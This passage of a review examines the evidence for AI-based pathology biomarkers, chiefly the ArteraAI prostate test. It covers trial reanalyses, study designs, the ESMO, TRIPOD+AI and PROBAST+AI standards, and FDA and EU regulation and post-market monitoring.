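2. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide on the log scale, which gives standard errors of 0.306 and 0.226.
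3. The logarithms differ by 0.995, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.306² + 0.226²), or 0.380.
4. The difference is therefore 2.62 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.009.

This agrees with the published figure. The ratio of the two hazard ratios is 0.37, with a confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.78, so the true interaction could be anywhere from fairly modest to very large.

The same data show why the study needed both treatment groups. Among men who had radiotherapy alone, those who tested positive developed metastases at 1.93 times the rate of those who tested negative. Among men who also had hormone therapy, the ratio was 0.72, with an interval that included 1. The biomarker would have looked like an ordinary prognostic marker in a study of the first group alone, and would have had no clear link to metastasis in a study of the second.

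### What RTOG 9408 leaves open

Randomisation rules out doctors' choices as the cause of the interaction, and chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the trial may have been used as a test set before. *An AI-derived digital pathology-based biomarker to predict the benefit of androgen deprivation*, a 2022 conference abstract by Spratt, Sun and colleagues, describes testing what appears to be an earlier locked model in RTOG 9408. That model was trained on data from 3,935 men and classed 39% of the trial's patients as positive, compared with 34% for the published model. The abstract's interaction p-value was 0.0021.

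The main text of the 2023 article does not mention this earlier test. If the test's results influenced the later model, RTOG 9408 had partly become tuning data. The published result is the weaker of the two, so the team did not simply keep the version that looked best, but validation in a fresh trial would be more convincing. The article also describes the two statisticians who ran the validation as independent, although it lists both as employees of Artera, which part-funded the study.

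The result is least certain for men who tested negative. Spratt and colleagues conclude that most men at intermediate risk did not benefit from hormone therapy. But the confidence interval for men who tested negative, 0.59 to 1.43, includes 0.64, the average effect in the whole trial. Hormone therapy could have prevented metastasis in as many as 3.7 of every 100 of these men. The trial provides good evidence that men who test positive benefit more, but much weaker evidence that men who test negative can safely go without hormone therapy, and doctors would mostly use the test to decide who can go without it.

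The published intervals imply an interaction p-value of about 0.03 for death from prostate cancer, without correction for testing several outcomes. The team found no significant interaction for overall survival (p = 0.23), which is unsurprising because 78% of the deaths had other causes. The trial therefore cannot show that choosing treatment by the test would leave survival unchanged.

Treatment has also changed. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*, by Wegener, Ng and colleagues (2026), points out that most men in the older trials received conventional radiation doses. Hormone therapy may add less benefit at today's higher doses.

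### Related results and the missing replication

In *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked a related question about men with high-risk cancer, who often have hormone therapy for more than two years. They trained a new model on six trials and tested it on 1,192 men from a seventh, RTOG 9202, which had compared 28 months of hormone therapy with 4 months.

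The longer treatment reduced distant metastasis in the 785 biomarker-positive men (hazard ratio 0.55, 0.41 to 0.73) but had no detectable effect in the 407 biomarker-negative men (1.06, 0.61 to 1.84). The reported interaction p-value is 0.04, and recalculating it from the intervals gives 0.039. The ratio of the two hazard ratios is 0.52 (0.28 to 0.97), so the evidence for an interaction is weaker than in RTOG 9408. Armstrong and colleagues write that about a third of high-risk men could "safely be spared" the extra 24 months. This claim is too strong, because the interval for negative men again includes the average benefit in the whole trial, a hazard ratio of 0.64.

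The study supports the general idea that slides contain information about the benefit of hormone therapy, but it does not replicate the first test because the model, the patients and the treatment question were all different.

Other studies have reported similar interactions. *Multimodal artificial intelligence prediction of abiraterone efficacy*, a post-hoc analysis of the STAMPEDE trials, reports an interaction p-value of 0.02 for another hormone drug. UroToday's *Validation of an artificial intelligence based prognostic biomarker* describes an analysis of just 51 men, with an interaction p-value of 0.04, and the researchers call that analysis largely hypothesis-generating. Several p-values just below 0.05 could reflect real but modest effects, or selective reporting from a larger number of analyses. Readers cannot tell which without knowing how many combinations of trial, drug and outcome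 researchers tried.

A direct replication would apply the unchanged short-term model to another randomised trial, such as RTOG 0815, which tested short-term hormone therapy alongside higher-dose radiotherapy. According to The Cancer Letter's *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (2026), a retrospective analysis of that trial found that a rival test based on gene activity predicted the benefit of adding hormone therapy. This makes it more plausible that the benefit depends on the tumour, but it does not validate Artera's model.

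Outside specialists have been cautious. *Biomarkers in prostate cancer* (Spohn, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025), a statement for German radiation oncologists, calls the results promising but says that prospective validation is missing, whereas several gene tests for breast cancer have been through prospective trials. The US guideline network NCCN lists the Artera test but wants further validation before doctors base treatment on it alone, according to *Cost-effectiveness of an artificial intelligence predictive model for guiding androgen deprivation therapy* (Courtney, Shih and colleagues, 2026). *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* reports that the FDA's 2025 authorisation covers only prognosis.

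### What each study design can show

| Design | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stored samples from a finished randomised trial | Whether a treatment effect differs by marker, with long follow-up | Old treatments and missing samples |
| Silent running alongside care | Accuracy in current patients and equipment | No evidence about how doctors respond |
| Randomising treatment in marker-positive and marker-negative patients | Whether a current treatment's effect differs by marker | Many patients and a long wait |
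| Randomising treatment only in marker-positive patients | Whether the treatment works in them | No test of interaction |
| Randomising use of the biomarker | Whether using it improves decisions and outcomes | Dilution, because many patients get the same care either way |

**Silent running** suits a test that predicts something a laboratory can check soon afterwards. Campanella and colleagues built a model that predicts from an ordinary slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR (*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker detection*, 2025). Patients with such mutations can take targeted drugs. Laboratories often run a rapid genetic test first, but it uses up tissue needed for full sequencing.

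The model had an AUC of 0.847 in internal testing and 0.870 on slides from other centres. The team then ran it on new patients' slides as they arrived, without using the results in care, and the AUC was 0.890. The team calculated that the model could have replaced up to 43% of the rapid tests without lowering accuracy. This is good evidence that the model works in a live laboratory. The 43% is a projection, because nobody acted on the predictions, and staff who did see them might still have ordered the rapid test.

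**Biomarker-stratified trials** test every patient for the biomarker, then randomise treatment within each biomarker group. The BALANCE trial did this with PAM50, a gene-activity test, in men whose prostate cancer had returned after surgery. In The ASCO Post's *Biomarker-Driven Apalutamide Therapy for Patients With Recurrent Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, who led the trial, calls PAM50 the "first and only prospectively validated predictive biomarker" for hormone therapy in prostate cancer. He evidently places the evidence for the Artera test, whose study he also led, in a lower category.

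To test for an interaction between a biomarker and a treatment, researchers need to compare the same treatments in patients with low and high biomarker scores. PREDICT-RT, an ongoing trial described by Spohn and colleagues, instead tests shorter hormone therapy in men with lower genomic risk and an additional drug in men with higher risk. It can show whether each change is a good idea in the group where it is tested, but not whether the genomic score predicts the benefit of either.

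**Trials that randomise use of the biomarker** test clinical utility most directly, but they can be inefficient. If the result would change treatment for 27.5% of patients, the other 72.5% get the same care in both arms, and the average difference between the arms is 27.5% of the benefit to the patients affected. Detecting that difference takes about 13 times as many randomised patients (1/0.275²) as a trial that enrols only patients whose treatment would change. Researchers can avoid this by testing everyone and randomising only those for whom the biomarker and usual practice disagree, as the MINDACT trial of a 70-gene breast-cancer score did.

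A positive result can also be hard to interpret. Biomarker-guided care may beat usual care because it gives more people an effective drug, even if the biomarker selects them no better than chance.

### Effects on decisions and on health

Wegener and colleagues used the Artera test at 28 Australian centres and recorded each man's treatment decision before and after the result. The decision changed for 55 of the first 200 men (27.5%). Of the 74 men who had planned to have hormone therapy, 52 dropped it, while 3 of the other 126 added it.

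The trial, called ASTuTE, had no control group, so some men might have changed their minds after a second consultation even without a test result. It ran in partnership with Artera and has not yet reported health outcomes. In ASTuTE, 15% of results were positive, compared with 34% in RTOG 9408, which suggests that today's patients differ considerably from the men in whom the team validated the test.

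Of the 30 positive men, 17 did not receive hormone therapy, mostly because their estimated risk of metastasis in the same report was under 3%. Their choice was reasonable. If a man's ten-year risk without the drugs is 2.5% and the hazard ratio of 0.34 applies, treatment lowers it to about 0.9%, so roughly 60 such men would need treatment to prevent one metastasis.

Randomised trials of other AI biomarkers have produced mixed results. One of the few to report deaths is *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which included 15,965 patients in Taiwan. An algorithm used an ordinary electrocardiogram to estimate each patient's risk of death and, in the intervention group, warned the doctor if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.83,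 with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99.

High-risk patients in the intervention group received more intensive care, which could explain the reduction in deaths. The reduction was concentrated in those patients, as expected if the warnings caused it. But the interval only just excludes no effect, and the result may depend on how much spare intensive care capacity a hospital has, so it needs to be replicated elsewhere.

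*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested an AI risk score in breast screening. More than 105,000 women had either the usual reading by two radiologists or a reading guided by the score, in which a second radiologist read only the highest-risk scans. The AI approach reduced the reading workload by 44%.

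The main concern was that AI-supported screening might miss more cancers. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the trial's margin. This does not show that it saves lives, but for a health service short of radiologists, the reduced workload may be a good enough reason to adopt it.

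The NHS-Galleri blood test, by contrast, did not reduce the number of late-stage cancers despite its high specificity.

### When stored samples or silent running are enough

The strongest argument against always requiring a trial is the time it takes. A trial to show that men with a negative Artera result can omit hormone therapy would need about 2,270 such men and 15 years of follow-up. This assumes that 7% develop metastases within 15 years and that the trial must rule out an increase of 3 percentage points with 80% power. By the end of the trial, radiotherapy and scanning will have changed again. Meanwhile, many men may have side effects from drugs they did not need.

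Waiting also costs money. Courtney and colleagues estimate that using the Artera test instead of current risk groups would save $12,296 per patient and add about four days of healthy life (0.01 years). However, they assumed that survival would be the same under both approaches. If the test wrongly led some men to go without an effective treatment, the true result could be much worse, so the estimate cannot replace evidence of safety.

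Developers may also replace a model before its trial ends. The multicentre evaluation of Epic's second sepsis model, for example, appeared four years after the model's release. If a trial's slides have been stored, a laboratory can run a new version on them in days and see whether the classifications change. But each time developers adjust a version in response to the results, that trial becomes a weaker test of the next one.

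Spratt and colleagues defend their use of an archived trial by citing a 2009 paper by Simon, Paik and Hayes, *Use of archived specimens in evaluation of prognostic and predictive biomarkers*. According to that paper, stored samples can provide strong evidence if enough patients have samples, the researchers fix the test and the analysis plan beforehand, and a second, similar study confirms the result. The short-term Artera model meets the first condition reasonably well, with slides from 81% of the trial's eligible men, but it still needs confirmation in a second, similar study.

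That confirmation could come from another archived trial. For many treatment-predictive biomarkers, two such results would be a sensible minimum. A new trial is harder to avoid when a negative biomarker result would lead doctors to withhold a treatment that prolongs life, or when no finished trial compared the treatments doctors now use.

For other claims, a new randomised trial would add little. The EGFR model only has to detect a mutation that other trials have already shown to matter for treatment, and sequencing can catch its mistakes. A prognostic score may also need no new trial if earlier ones have shown that a treatment reduces risk by a similar proportion in everyone. External validation can then show whether the predicted risks are accurate, and net benefit can show whether using them would lead to better decisions.

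Retrospective evidence is least adequate when a biomarker's benefit depends on how people respond. Stored samples cannot show whether nurses will ignore an alert, whether a patient with a negative screening result will dismiss later symptoms, or whether finding a tumour earlier will prolong life. A hospital can often study an alert quickly by randomising wards or doctors, because the outcomes occur within weeks. Screening healthy people takes much longer to evaluate, but the case for a randomised trial is strongest there because screening exposes many people who will never have the disease to false alarms and unnecessary procedures.

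## What do regulators and professional standards require?

Few doctors can weigh all this evidence before they order a test, so they depend on professional societies, which publish requirements for new biomarkers, and on regulators, who decide what companies may sell. These bodies generally want evidence from independent patients, but none states how many cohorts are enough. In at least one prominent case, the US regulator published less evidence than the professional standards call for.

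### ESMO's requirements for cancer biomarkers

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published its requirements for AI-based biomarkers, known as EBAI, online in November 2025. The evidence they require depends on what the algorithm does. Aldea and colleagues consulted 37 experts in four rounds of anonymous voting (the Delphi method) and defined consensus as at least 75% agreement.

| Class | What the algorithm does | Example | Minimum evidence |
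|---|---|---|---|
| A | Measures an established biomarker from the data a human expert would use | Share of tumour cells that stain for the protein PD-L1 | Agreement with at least two experts, who see neither the algorithm's results nor each other's |
| B | Predicts an established biomarker from different data | EGFR mutation, from an ordinary slide | Comparison with the standard test in existing data |
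| C1 | Predicts the course of disease from a new pattern | Risk of recurrence, from a slide | Good-quality retrospective data and comparison with prognostic markers already in use |
| C2 | Predicts who benefits from a treatment | Response to immunotherapy, from a chest scan | Comparison of treatment groups or with a validated predictive marker; a prospective trial if the treatment is new |

The requirements get stricter as a model's output becomes harder to check. A pathologist can check a model's count of stained cells by recounting them, but nobody can confirm a predicted ten-year risk by looking at a slide.

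Stricter rules apply if an algorithm is to replace an existing method. A class A tool must make errors no more often than trained experts disagree with one another, and a class B tool must agree with standard molecular tests at least as well as those tests agree with one another. Until a class B tool meets that standard, a laboratory should confirm its negative results. Some tools cannot replace the laboratory test however accurate they are. For example, an algorithm may detect that a tumour has a mutated KRAS gene without identifying the mutation, and certain drugs work only against the G12C mutation.

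For every class, EBAI requires an independent validation cohort, several performance measures including calibration, and consistent results across scanners and laboratory methods. Developers may not apply a biomarker to another cancer or type of sample without testing it there. For a tool that replaces an existing method, independence means no overlap in patients, data sources or collection processes, a standard that many cohorts researchers call external would not meet.

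Fairness is recommended but not mandatory. Aldea and colleagues define it as the absence of bias within a single cohort, for example by race or income, and treat differences between populations as part of generalisability. A developer could therefore meet the mandatory requirements with good results in two countries without reporting whether the score works equally well in men and women. Explanations of the algorithm's output are also optional, but the panel recommends simple checks for whether the algorithm relies on shortcuts. For instance, covering the tumour in an image should reduce accuracy more than covering the background.

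EBAI recommends the net reclassification improvement as one measure for comparing a prognostic score with older models, but Van Calster and colleagues call this measure invalid.

### Disagreements and interests on the panel

A majority of the panel favoured requiring a class B tool to run silently in a real laboratory before doctors use it, but the majority was too small for consensus, so the silent run remains a recommendation. Even if a class B tool were as accurate as molecular testing, 28.6% of the experts would want a confirmatory test before treatment.

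The most important disagreement was about biomarkers that predict the benefit of a standard treatment. The panel agreed on a prospective trial when the treatment is new. For standard treatments, a majority thought prospective validation might be necessary, but again there was no consensus. The ArteraAI prostate test, which Aldea and colleagues use as their leading example of class C2, predicts the benefit of hormone therapy, a standard treatment, so EBAI leaves open whether the test needs a prospective trial.

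EBAI is also unclear about whether a biomarker must be shown to be useful. Aldea and colleagues write that a biomarker is ready for clinical use only when it has regulatory clearance and demonstrated clinical utility. But EBAI's minimum evidence for a prognostic score is retrospective and need not include a study of whether the score improves doctors' decisions.

Several authors have financial ties to companies in this field. Kather, one of the two corresponding authors, owns shares in StratifAI and Synagen and has consulted for Mindpeak, which makes pathology software. Salto-Tellez is a scientific adviser to Mindpeak and Sonrai, and many others have received fees from drug companies. ESMO reviewed the declarations, and a panel without such ties would probably have lacked expertise. Accepting retrospective data for classes B and C1 is defensible, but it benefits developers, so readers should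 know about these ties.

### Reporting a study and judging it

Two general checklists apply to prediction models in every field of medicine. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report, but it is not intended for appraising quality. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) serves that purpose, with 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers evaluated it.

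A team that tests a score on only 40 patients, all from the hospital that developed it, can satisfy TRIPOD+AI completely if it describes this openly. A reviewer who uses PROBAST+AI should still object to the small sample and conclude that the study provides little evidence about how the score would perform at other hospitals.

The next table lists the items that bear most directly on external validation, with their numbers in the checklists.

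| Topic | What researchers report under TRIPOD+AI | What reviewers assess under PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Source and representativeness of the data (5a), setting and number of centres (6a), differences from the development data (16, 20c) | Whether the patients are representative (1.3) |
| Predictors | Definition, timing and blinding (9b) | Whether they were available when doctors would use the model (2.4) |
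| Size | Reasons for the sample size (10) | Whether the size was reasonable (4.2) |
| Performance | Measures used (12e) and results with confidence intervals, including key subgroups (23a) | Whether the evaluation was appropriate, for example covering calibration, discrimination and net benefit (4.7) |
| Variation between hospitals | Methods (12d) and results, if examined (23b) | No separate question |
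| Recalibration or other updates | Methods (12f) and results (24) | No separate question |

Because item 23b includes the words "if examined", a team with data from ten hospitals can follow the checklist and publish only the average performance. PROBAST+AI does not address this omission, since none of its 18 evaluation questions is about how much performance varied from one hospital to another.

PROBAST+AI also does not require an external cohort. Question 4.1 rules out only an evaluation based entirely on the patients used to fit the model, so a sound cross-validation at one hospital can have a low risk of bias. Reviewers separately judge whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the use they have in mind, which Moons and colleagues call applicability. The same study can therefore raise no concern about applicability for one hospital and serious concern for another.

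Neither checklist certifies a model. Their agreement is also weaker support than it may seem, because Collins, Moons, Riley and Van Calster helped write both, along with much of the statistical guidance behind them.

### The evidence FDA accepted for ArteraAI Prostate

On 31 July 2025, the FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market (FDA, 2025). The software analyses biopsy slides from men aged 55 or over whose prostate cancer has not spread. It estimates their ten-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. Doctors are to use the result alongside other clinical information. The authorisation does not cover predicting who will benefit from a treatment.

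Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. The developer trained the algorithm on data from 10,009 patients, mostly from randomised trials, locked it, and then tested it on stored slides from 886 men at three US sites.

| Risk category | Men | Metastases within 10 years | Estimated 10-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 144 | 30 | 28.1% (19.4–37.5%) |
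| Intermediate | 214 | 12 | 6.6% (3.6–10.8%) |
| Low | 528 | 13 | 3.3% (1.8–5.6%) |
| All | 886 | 55 | 8.1% (6.1–10.4%) |

FDA concluded that risk was significantly higher in the high category than in the whole cohort, and significantly lower in the low category, and that both differences were large enough to matter clinically. The evidence on deaths from prostate cancer is much more limited, because only 13 men died of it within ten years.

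The summary does not report an AUC, a calibration plot or a net benefit, but its figures allow a rough check of usefulness. Men in the high category had a risk of 28%, and the remaining men had an average risk of about 4%. For any risk threshold between those two figures, treating only the high category more intensively would be better than treating everyone or no one that way. But doctors already sort these men into risk groups by tumour grade, stage and a blood test. EBAI would require a comparison with those groups. The summary contains none, although Artera had the groups on record for 877 of the 886 men.

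The results for Black men show how little a small subgroup analysis can prove. Only six metastases occurred among the 72 Black men. The estimated risk for the 36 in the low category was 9.0% (interval 1.3% to 26.3%), compared with 2.9% for other men in that category. FDA warned that the numbers were limited, yet its summary describes the risk categories as "validated" in both groups. The data can't show whether the low-risk label is accurate for Black men or seriously understates their risk.

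To test repeatability, three laboratories each scanned slides from 52 patients five times on the same model of scanner. For 45 patients, all 15 scans gave the same category. For the other seven, at least one scan gave a different category, and for three of them, all five scans from one laboratory differed from the usual result. Artera had deliberately included six patients close to a cut-off, so changes would probably be less common in ordinary practice. Even so, the study shows that the laboratory alone can change the category of a patient near a cut-off.

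The authorised device's training data included 1,721 men from RTOG 9408, the trial in which Spratt and colleagues tested the hormone-therapy biomarker, so that trial cannot serve as an independent test of the device. The device also uses a different algorithm, which analyses only the slide images, whereas the biomarker combined them with clinical data.

This file is fairly good by market standards. Aldea and colleagues cite research that found no clinical validation data for more than 40% of the AI devices the FDA had authorised.

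### ArteraAI Breast and risks taken from the test cohort

FDA's decision created a category that other companies can use if their devices meet requirements called special controls. The manufacturer must describe its data, show that results are repeatable, and validate the device in patients who represent the intended users and whose data were not used to develop it. It must also analyse relevant subgroups and state in the labelling where the device may fail. The controls do not set a minimum number of patients or sites.

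The FDA then cleared ArteraAI Breast in May 2026 through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Artera compared it with ArteraAI Prostate, although the new device examines a different cancer, uses surgical tissue instead of biopsies, and adds the patient's age, tumour size and lymph-node status. Despite this legal equivalence, Artera still had to supply evidence from patients with breast cancer.

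FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes 1,271 patients with early hormone-sensitive breast cancer. The ten-year risk of distant metastasis was 2.8% in the low-risk group and 16.6% in the high-risk group. The patients came from three US sites, but one supplied 1,031 (81%) and another only 54. At the average risk of 7.6%, about four of those 54 would develop metastases, too few to tell whether the score works there. FDA does not report results by site for either device, so readers cannot calculate how much performance varied between sites.

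A more serious problem is that the risks shown to patients come from the validation cohort itself. The device's report gives the metastasis rate observed in that cohort among people with similar scores. Someone with a score of 40, for example, would see 13.1%, the rate observed for scores between 30 and 50. In effect, Artera used the validation cohort to calibrate the device, so only data from new patients can show whether the reported risks are accurate. If the dominant site treats its patients unusually well, people elsewhere will see risks that are too low.

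In the high-risk group, the ten-year risk of metastasis was 20.1% for White patients but 6.4% for Black patients. The estimate for Black patients is imprecise because it is based on four metastases among 63 people, and the two confidence intervals just overlap. If the difference is real, the report greatly overstates the risk for Black patients with high scores.

The repeatability study was stronger than the one for prostate cancer because it used two scanner models. Comparing FDA's results for the two models shows that three of the 50 samples usually fell into a different category on each, and all three had scores near the cut-off of 30.

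### The authorised claim and the laboratory report

Artera also offers its prostate test as a laboratory service, for which it makes broader claims. Artera's *NCCN Favorable Intermediate Risk Example Test Report* (2026) includes a positive or negative result for short-term hormone therapy. An Artera brochure adds a result for the drug abiraterone.

| Result | Authorised device | Laboratory version |
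|---|---|---|
| 10-year risk of metastasis | Yes | Yes |
| 10-year risk of death from prostate cancer | Yes, as a category | Yes |
| Separate result on suitability for active surveillance | No | Yes, for lower-risk men |
| Benefit from short-term hormone therapy | No | Yes, for intermediate-risk men |
| Benefit from abiraterone | No | Yes, for higher-risk men |

A doctor could easily assume that the FDA has assessed all of these. Press coverage in Urology Times (2025) adds to the confusion by reporting the authorisation but describing a test that does not match the authorised device, because it uses clinical data as well as images.

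The example report states that a man with a negative result "will likely not benefit" from adding hormone therapy. The trial evidence does not support a claim that firm, because it could not rule out an average-sized benefit in men who tested negative. Artera also writes that 575 of 851 men in a validation study (68%) had a negative result, "indicating they could avoid treatment". That percentage measures how often the algorithm gives a negative result and does not show whether those men can safely go without hormone therapy.

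### Laboratory tests in the US and the rules in Europe

US laboratories can offer tests they have designed themselves without FDA authorisation. Inspectors under a separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), check whether a laboratory measures accurately, but not whether the result predicts what the laboratory claims. A 2024 FDA rule would have phased in device requirements for these tests, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, and FDA withdrew it that September. A machine-learning biomarker offered this way can therefore make bolder claims than an FDA-authorised test while receiving less outside review.

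The European Union makes less of a distinction between commercial products and tests that a hospital makes for itself. Its regulations on diagnostics and medical devices cover both, as Aldea and colleagues explain. The diagnostics regulation, known as the IVDR, requires three kinds of evidence: that the marker has a scientific link to the disease, that the test measures it reliably, and that results correspond to the patient's condition. For cancer tests, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews this evidence. A hospital can avoid that review for its own test under certain conditions, including that no equivalent commercial product meets its patients' needs. The regulation does not require proof that patients fare better with the test or specify how many cohorts must be studied.

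Products that need such a review also fall under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on data quality, human oversight and monitoring. Aldea and colleagues warn that the overlap between the laws may complicate procedures.

EBAI is an unreliable guide to which legal category applies. Its table places new outcome predictors in class D, the EU's highest risk class for diagnostics, but under rules that cover infections, transfusion and tissue matching. Cancer tests and tests for selecting a drug normally belong in class C. The table also gives the expected FDA class for such predictors as III, the highest, which requires full premarket approval, but FDA put ArteraAI Prostate in class II.

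### Qualifying a biomarker for drug trials

Regulators can also qualify a biomarker, which means accepting it for use in drug research. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified PathAI's liver-biopsy tool, AIM-NASH, in March 2025, and FDA did so in December 2025. The tool scores fat, inflammation, cell damage and scarring in trials of drugs for MASH, a serious form of fatty liver disease, and a pathologist reviews its results.

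Once regulators have qualified a tool, any drug company can use it for the stated purpose without justifying it from the beginning, but qualification does not permit hospitals to diagnose patients with it. Device authorisation allows a company to sell a product for patient care. A drug company that wants to use the product to measure a trial's outcome must still convince the regulator that it suits that purpose.

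Clinical trials and diagnosis tolerate different errors. A trial compares averages over hundreds of people, so random misreadings make a real drug effect harder to detect but do not favour either group. For a patient awaiting a diagnosis, a single misreading can lead to the wrong treatment. A trial is more vulnerable to a change in the algorithm between the first biopsy and the last, which could look like a change in the disease, so the same version has to stay locked throughout the trial.

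### Monitoring and changes after authorisation

EBAI (Aldea and colleagues) calls for continuous automated monitoring once a biomarker is in use, with alerts when performance falls, the data change or bias appears. It also calls for developers to compare any updated version with the previous one, at least on existing data. It does not specify how large a decline in performance should trigger an alert.

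Their plan suits a tool that counts stained cells, because a pathologist can check a sample of its results the same week. It is much harder to apply to a tool that predicts ten-year risk. Until outcomes accumulate, a hospital that adopted ArteraAI Prostate could monitor only the scores, such as the share of men in the high category, which was 16% in FDA's validation cohort.

FDA's special controls do not require Artera to measure accuracy after launch. Artera must still follow the general rules for devices, including reporting adverse events, but these reports are unlikely to reveal a miscalibrated score. If a man in the low category develops metastases, nobody can tell from his case whether the true risk was 3% or 9%. In Europe, the IVDR requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence on a test's performance after launch, which is closer to what EBAI recommends.

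FDA controls changes to Artera's devices. Each device has a predetermined change control plan, which lists modifications the company may make without a new application. The prostate test's plan covers only additional scanners. According to Innolitics, Artera must validate each one by the process it used for the original scanner and meet acceptance criteria set in advance. The breast test's plan also covers new file formats. Neither plan lets the company retrain the algorithm or move a cut-off, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. These limits protect the locked model, but the plans offer no quick way to correct risk estimates that turn out to be wrong.

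The final table compares the main requirements. None of them requires a developer to show how much performance varies between hospitals, and only EBAI's guidance on class C calls for cohorts from several regions.

| Source | Independence | Number of cohorts | Calibration | Usefulness | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAI, by Aldea and colleagues | Required | At least one; several for class C, with no number given | Required | Decision curves suggested; trial only to predict response to a new treatment | Continuous and automated |
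| TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues | Report differences from development data | Report the number of centres | Report if measured | Report if measured | Not covered |
| PROBAST+AI, by Moons and colleagues | Check for leakage; internal validation can pass | Not covered | Assessed | Net benefit assessed | Not covered |
| Special controls, by FDA | Required | No minimum | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; general device rules apply |
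| EU diagnostics regulation | No fixed design | No minimum | No specific rule | No proof of better outcomes needed | Follow-up of performance required |
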